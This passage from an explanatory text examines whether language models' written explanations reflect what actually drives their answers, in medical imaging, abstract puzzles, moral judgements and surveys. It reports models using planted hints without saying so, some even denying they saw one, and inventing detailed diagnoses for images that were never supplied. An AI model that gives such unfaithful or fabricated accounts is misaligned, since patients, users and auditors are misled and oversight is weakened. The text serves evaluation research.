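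Each of these tests should also check for cues that the developer didn't mark. When researchers tried to remove the cues that let a network predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beans, the network learned others. A melanoma classifier trained to ignore pen marks may rely on rulers instead, so it needs testing on photographs without rulers and on photographs from another clinic.

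## Reasons that language models state in words

A language model can write that a skin lesion's border is irregular, that its colour is even, and that the border matters more. A heatmap over the lesion can't distinguish the border from the colour. In words, a model can name the evidence, mention what is missing and say how much each item matters, so a dermatologist can dispute each claim separately.

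The drawback is that a stated explanation is more output from the model, whereas an attribution is a measurement of the model, though possibly a poor one. A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, one token at a time, by choosing likely continuations. It learned which continuations are likely mostly from text that people wrote, so its explanation of a melanoma diagnosis will tend to resemble a dermatologist's, whatever led to the diagnosis. Training a model to give explanations that overlap with human ones makes the overlap less informative, and language models have had something like that training from the start.

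### Correct answers with flawed reasons

Comparing stated reasons with human ones can still expose bad reasons. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, 207 multiple-choice questions from a diagnostic picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4V had to respond in three sections, first describing the image, then recalling relevant medical knowledge, and finally reasoning to an answer. A physician from the relevant specialty graded each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the journal's explanation as a guide.

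GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material, though the difference was not statistically significant. But 35.5% of its correct answers (about 60 of 169) had at least one flawed section. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

A flawed description doesn't always mean that the diagnosis rested on the wrong evidence. In one case GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two lesions shown from different angles had the same cause. It may have based the diagnosis on something it didn't describe, or the mistake may not have mattered. The grades were also uncertain, because when a second physician graded 34 of the cases, agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where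 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Nobody graded the physicians' own explanations, so there is no human rate to compare with the 35.5%.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) do provide a human rate in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule as well as the finished grid. They then judged whether each rule was the one the designers intended, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or incorrect.

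In one puzzle, the right answer is the colour in the middle of the input. The models received the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of the arbitrary numbers the researchers had assigned to the colours. A heatmap could not have expressed the "second smallest" step of this shortcut.

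| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

The size of the gap between models and people is uncertain. About 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids could not be classified, often because they were missing or unclear. If all of those were unintended, the human share of unintended rules would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true share could well be higher than 7%. People also saw the grids as pictures, so they had no colour codes to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they saw numbers, but they object to treating a high score on the numerical version as proof of humanlike reasoning.

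In over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the stated rule matched the grid that the model produced, whether or not the grid was correct. The matches with incorrect grids are better evidence that the model used its stated rule, because a rule is unlikely to reproduce a particular mistake by accident. However, the models reasoned at length before writing either the rule or the grid, so a model could have found the grid another way and then written a rule that fitted it. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test cases, the rule received the same classification every time in only 54% to 56% of the cases they could compare. A stated rule may therefore describe one attempt but not how the model usually solves that puzzle.

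Grading the rules can also reveal competence that accuracy misses. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it produced the intended rule for 40.0% of them but the correct grid for only 29.2%. It often misread the picture, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong.

All three models now have successors, which Beger and colleagues did not test. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent open models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, on 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind. It did not grade stated rules, but it used ten test grids per puzzle, so a rule based on a coincidence was less likely to succeed every time. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest average accuracy, at 63.5%, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Shortcuts are only one possible cause, because a model that knew every rule but made a mistake on 13%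 of the grids would get all ten right only about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25).

### The same verdict on different grounds

Moral questions rarely have a single intended reason. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares how people and models justify their verdicts on 500 short scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the scenarios. The study also tested four smaller open models. For three kinds of scenario, annotators and models chose their reasons from fixed lists. When they could choose several principles, the researchers measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, which is IoU applied to sets of principles. When they had to choose one reason, the researchers measured the share of pairs that chose the same one.

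| Reasons compared | Between annotators | Between annotators and models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds | 0.632 | 0.537 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.727 | 0.648 |

The overlap between annotators was only 0.420, so the model's overlap of 0.350 with them is not as low as it seems. Across the four rows, agreement between models and people was 83% to 89% as high as agreement between people.

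The models leaned in a consistent direction, so the remaining difference is not just noise. In one scenario, a driver refuses to pay a toll "because I stole this car". All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the scenarios about duties, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common choice (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

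Both reasons lead to the right verdict on the toll, but they could lead to different verdicts in other cases. Suppose a man fails to collect a friend's prescription because he was arrested for theft on the way to the pharmacy. Anyone who asks whether the excuse bears on the duty would accept it, since he couldn't have gone. A model that responded to the wrongdoing in the story might reject it. The study can't show that the models would make this mistake, because it compares only the reasons they state, which it explicitly says are not evidence of what caused the verdicts.

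### Hints that explanations leave out

To test whether a stated reason is faithful, researchers can plant a cue in the text of a question, such as a remark that suggests a particular answer. They ask the question with and without the hint. If the hint changes the answer, it must have influenced the model, and a complete explanation should mention it. The share of explanations that do so is

P(explanation mentions the hint | hint changed the answer)

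Suppose a hint changes 40 of a model's 100 answers to the one it suggests, and the explanations for 10 of those 40 answers mention the hint, a rate of 25%. The other 30 explanations give some other reason for an answer the model would not have given without the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that text suggesting an answer considerably changed models' outputs, but the models' written reasoning did not mention it, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, also use hints without mentioning them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes some cases in which reasoning models even wrote that they saw no hint in the question while using it. In a related test, *Faithful or Just Plausible?*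 checks whether closed-source models that people consult for medical advice invent justifications for an answer when its position in the list has biased them towards it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, since every explanation leaves things out. A model might use a hint to decide which answer to examine first, then accurately report the steps by which it confirmed that answer. But the omission still matters to anyone looking for shortcuts, because the hint is the shortcut, and an explanation that leaves it out would make the model look sound even if everything else in it is accurate.

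Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, extended such tests to chest X-rays. They altered the text or the image and scored the explanations of six vision-language models. On causal attribution, which measures whether an explanation credits what influenced the answer, proprietary models scored 25.0% and open models 1.4%, although some of the open models were equally accurate. The gap was much smaller on clinical fidelity, which measures how medically sound the explanations are (36.1% against 31.7%). Comparing the models only on accuracy or clinical fidelity would therefore have missed most of the difference.

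Moll and colleagues found that cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. A model could also acknowledge a planted cue and still fail to ground its explanation in the X-ray, so a high rate of mentioned hints doesn't show that the explanations are grounded in the image. Their scores agreed fairly well with those of four radiologists on causal attribution (rank correlation 0.670), but less well on fidelity (0.387). The scores barely agreed on whether the tone of an explanation suited the model's confidence (0.091), and Moll and colleagues advise caution about that measure.

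### Describing images that do not exist

Leaving the image out is a harsher test, because any visual evidence in the explanation must then be invented. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. They asked, for example, what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". They counted an answer as a "mirage" if the model described visual details without expressing doubt or noting that the image was missing. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average they produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions. With the kind of extra instructions that benchmarks commonly use, the rate for most models was 90% to 100%.

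The invented images often showed disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose missing images of five kinds, including skin photographs and brain scans, 200 times for each kind. Its diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, such a model might give a detailed, alarming diagnosis instead of asking for the photograph.

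A text-only model can also learn to write convincing visual explanations. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on questions and answers about chest X-rays with the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out test questions, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a grader comparing them with human reasons could have given full marks to a model that had never received an X-ray.

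That result doesn't prove that vision-language models ignore images when they have them, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to estimate how much the images matter by dividing each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, the average was 70% to 80%. But this ratio gives credit for guessing. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would retain 71% of its accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts chance first:

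share retained above chance = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

The table applies both measures to the paper's counts for two benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine). Questions in both have five answer options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model and benchmark | With images | Without images | Share retained | Share retained above chance |
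|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

GPT-5.1 still did surprisingly well without images, but Gemini 3 Pro lost most of its advantage over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's results also conflict with the paper's claim that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts come from a separate analysis in the paper, so a difference between runs may explain the conflict.

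GPT-5.1 was less accurate when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when it answered as if it had the image. They suggest that a model uses some patterns in the question only when it proceeds as if it had an image. Whatever the cause, developers who remove "guessable" questions from a benchmark by asking a model to guess will miss some.

Later work confirms that the problem is common but has not shown how to recognise it from an explanation. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 vision-language models. Its best detector reduced this to about 6% by using a separate network to check whether the image matches the question. This can catch a blank or unrelated picture, but not a model that ignores the correct X-ray, because the image still matches the question. *Mirage Probes* (2026)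 notes that nobody can observe such a case from the output alone, and instead compares a model's responses with and without the image.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist swap images, as Lotfinia and colleagues do, but also examine the model's explanations. They use real, blank and shuffled images, and count how often a model makes claims about what the image shows even though its answer is the same for every image. An unchanged answer may still be based on the image, because a shuffled image can happen to show the same disease. But if a model describes an enlarged heart and gives the same answer for a blank image, the description is poor evidence of what the answer depended on.

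### Reasons before and after the choice

A language model writes its tokens in order, so an explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, though the explanation could still be accurate. Asking for the reason first means it could influence the answer, but that answer may differ from the one the model would otherwise have given.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, measured how often this happens. They had three small open models answer a survey about affordable housing as residents with an assigned political party and housing type. Each model answered matched questions in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief rationale, and a rationale followed by a choice. The table gives the share of choices made with a rationale that differed from the choice made alone, based on 360 comparisons for each model and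 each order of choice and rationale.

| Model | Choice, then rationale | Rationale, then choice | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | 17.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | 33.9 |

The first column matters because the models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the second time. A rationale that comes after the choice can't change it, so the 20.6% for Phi-4 must come from this randomness or from the different instructions. Most of Phi-4's 29.7% may have the same causes. The order clearly mattered for Qwen and Gemma. Giving the rationale first made Gemma's answers less supportive of new housing by an average of 0.36 points on a four-point scale.

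In all three models, the rationales also mentioned distance more often when they came first, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Writing about how close the project was may have pushed some choices towards opposition, although the experiment didn't test this.

These results undermine the common practice of auditing a model by asking it to explain itself and assuming that the explanation also applies to its ordinary answers. If Gemma normally gives only a choice, the rationales it writes when asked to explain first describe a different procedure, which leads to a different choice about a third of the time. The finding may not hold for larger models or for questions with correct answers, which leave a model less room to change its choice.

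### When written reasoning is informative

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues against giving language models too much credit for plausible explanations of human decisions, such as why someone turned down a bet. Wang distinguishes between predicting a choice, writing a believable rationale for it, and identifying what actually produced it. Success at the first two doesn't establish the third, because a model could predict the choice from correlations and then add a plausible rationale. Wang cites research in which people did something similar, giving convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly manipulated.

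The argument also applies to a model's account of its own answers. Wang proposes that anyone who claims to have an explanation should specify what it is supposed to identify, rule out a system that merely rationalizes, choose a test that suits the claim, and limit the conclusion to the cases tested. For a melanoma model that cites an irregular border, the claim would be that the diagnosis depends on the border. The system to rule out would be a text-only model that writes equally good explanations, and the small Qwen model shows that such systems exist. A suitable test would be to smooth the border in the photograph and see whether the diagnosis changes. The conclusion would apply only to photographs like those in the test.

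This standard may be too strict for written reasoning that a model needs in order to reach the answer. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If it can't multiply two long numbers in a single step, it has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. The written text is then part of the calculation, and a reader can find the step that went wrong.

Developers can test whether a task needs written reasoning. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 problems when it has to answer immediately and 90 when it can reason in writing. At least 70 of the 90 correct answers depended on writing something. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) used this idea. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) explains that the earlier paper treated the reasoning as an afterthought if the answer was the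 same without it. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell, possibly because larger models could answer more of the questions without writing anything. If so, written reasoning on the same task may be less informative about a model's successor than about the model itself.

The hint experiments show that this defence of written reasoning fails when a shortcut is available, and those are the cases that matter in an audit for shortcuts. The experiments don't refute the defence for questions that a model needs written steps to answer, because a hint that gives away the answer removes that need. A model may need several written steps to calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight, but none to copy the dose that a doctor suggested in the question.

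Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the reasoning may help for reasons other than its meaning, because writing more tokens gives a model more computation whatever the tokens mean. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) tests whether the content matters in medical vision-language models. A program changes exactly one clinical detail in a model's reasoning, such as "left" to "right", so that a reader who relied only on the text would reach a different answer. If the model's answer changes accordingly, the detail seems to have mattered.

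The study found that whether the answer followed the edited reasoning depended mainly on how the researchers inserted the text and where they placed it. A changed answer may mean that the model relies on its reasoning, or only that it follows whatever text appears just before its answer, as it might follow a user's mistaken suggestion. *Position, Not Provenance* tries to separate these two explanations, and a developer who uses this test should also insert the same altered text as someone else's opinion. If the answer changes just as often, the test has measured how readily the model follows text, not how much it relies on its own reasoning.

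The case for written reasoning is probably weakest for the kind of images used in most of the heatmap experiments. A classifier can recognise an enlarged heart without writing anything, and a vision-language model may be able to do the same. Its explanation could then be accurate, but the task would not require it to be. A developer can test this by asking the same questions with the reasoning switched off. If accuracy hardly changes, it is best to treat the written reasons as suggestions for which parts of the X-ray to cover, repaint or swap.
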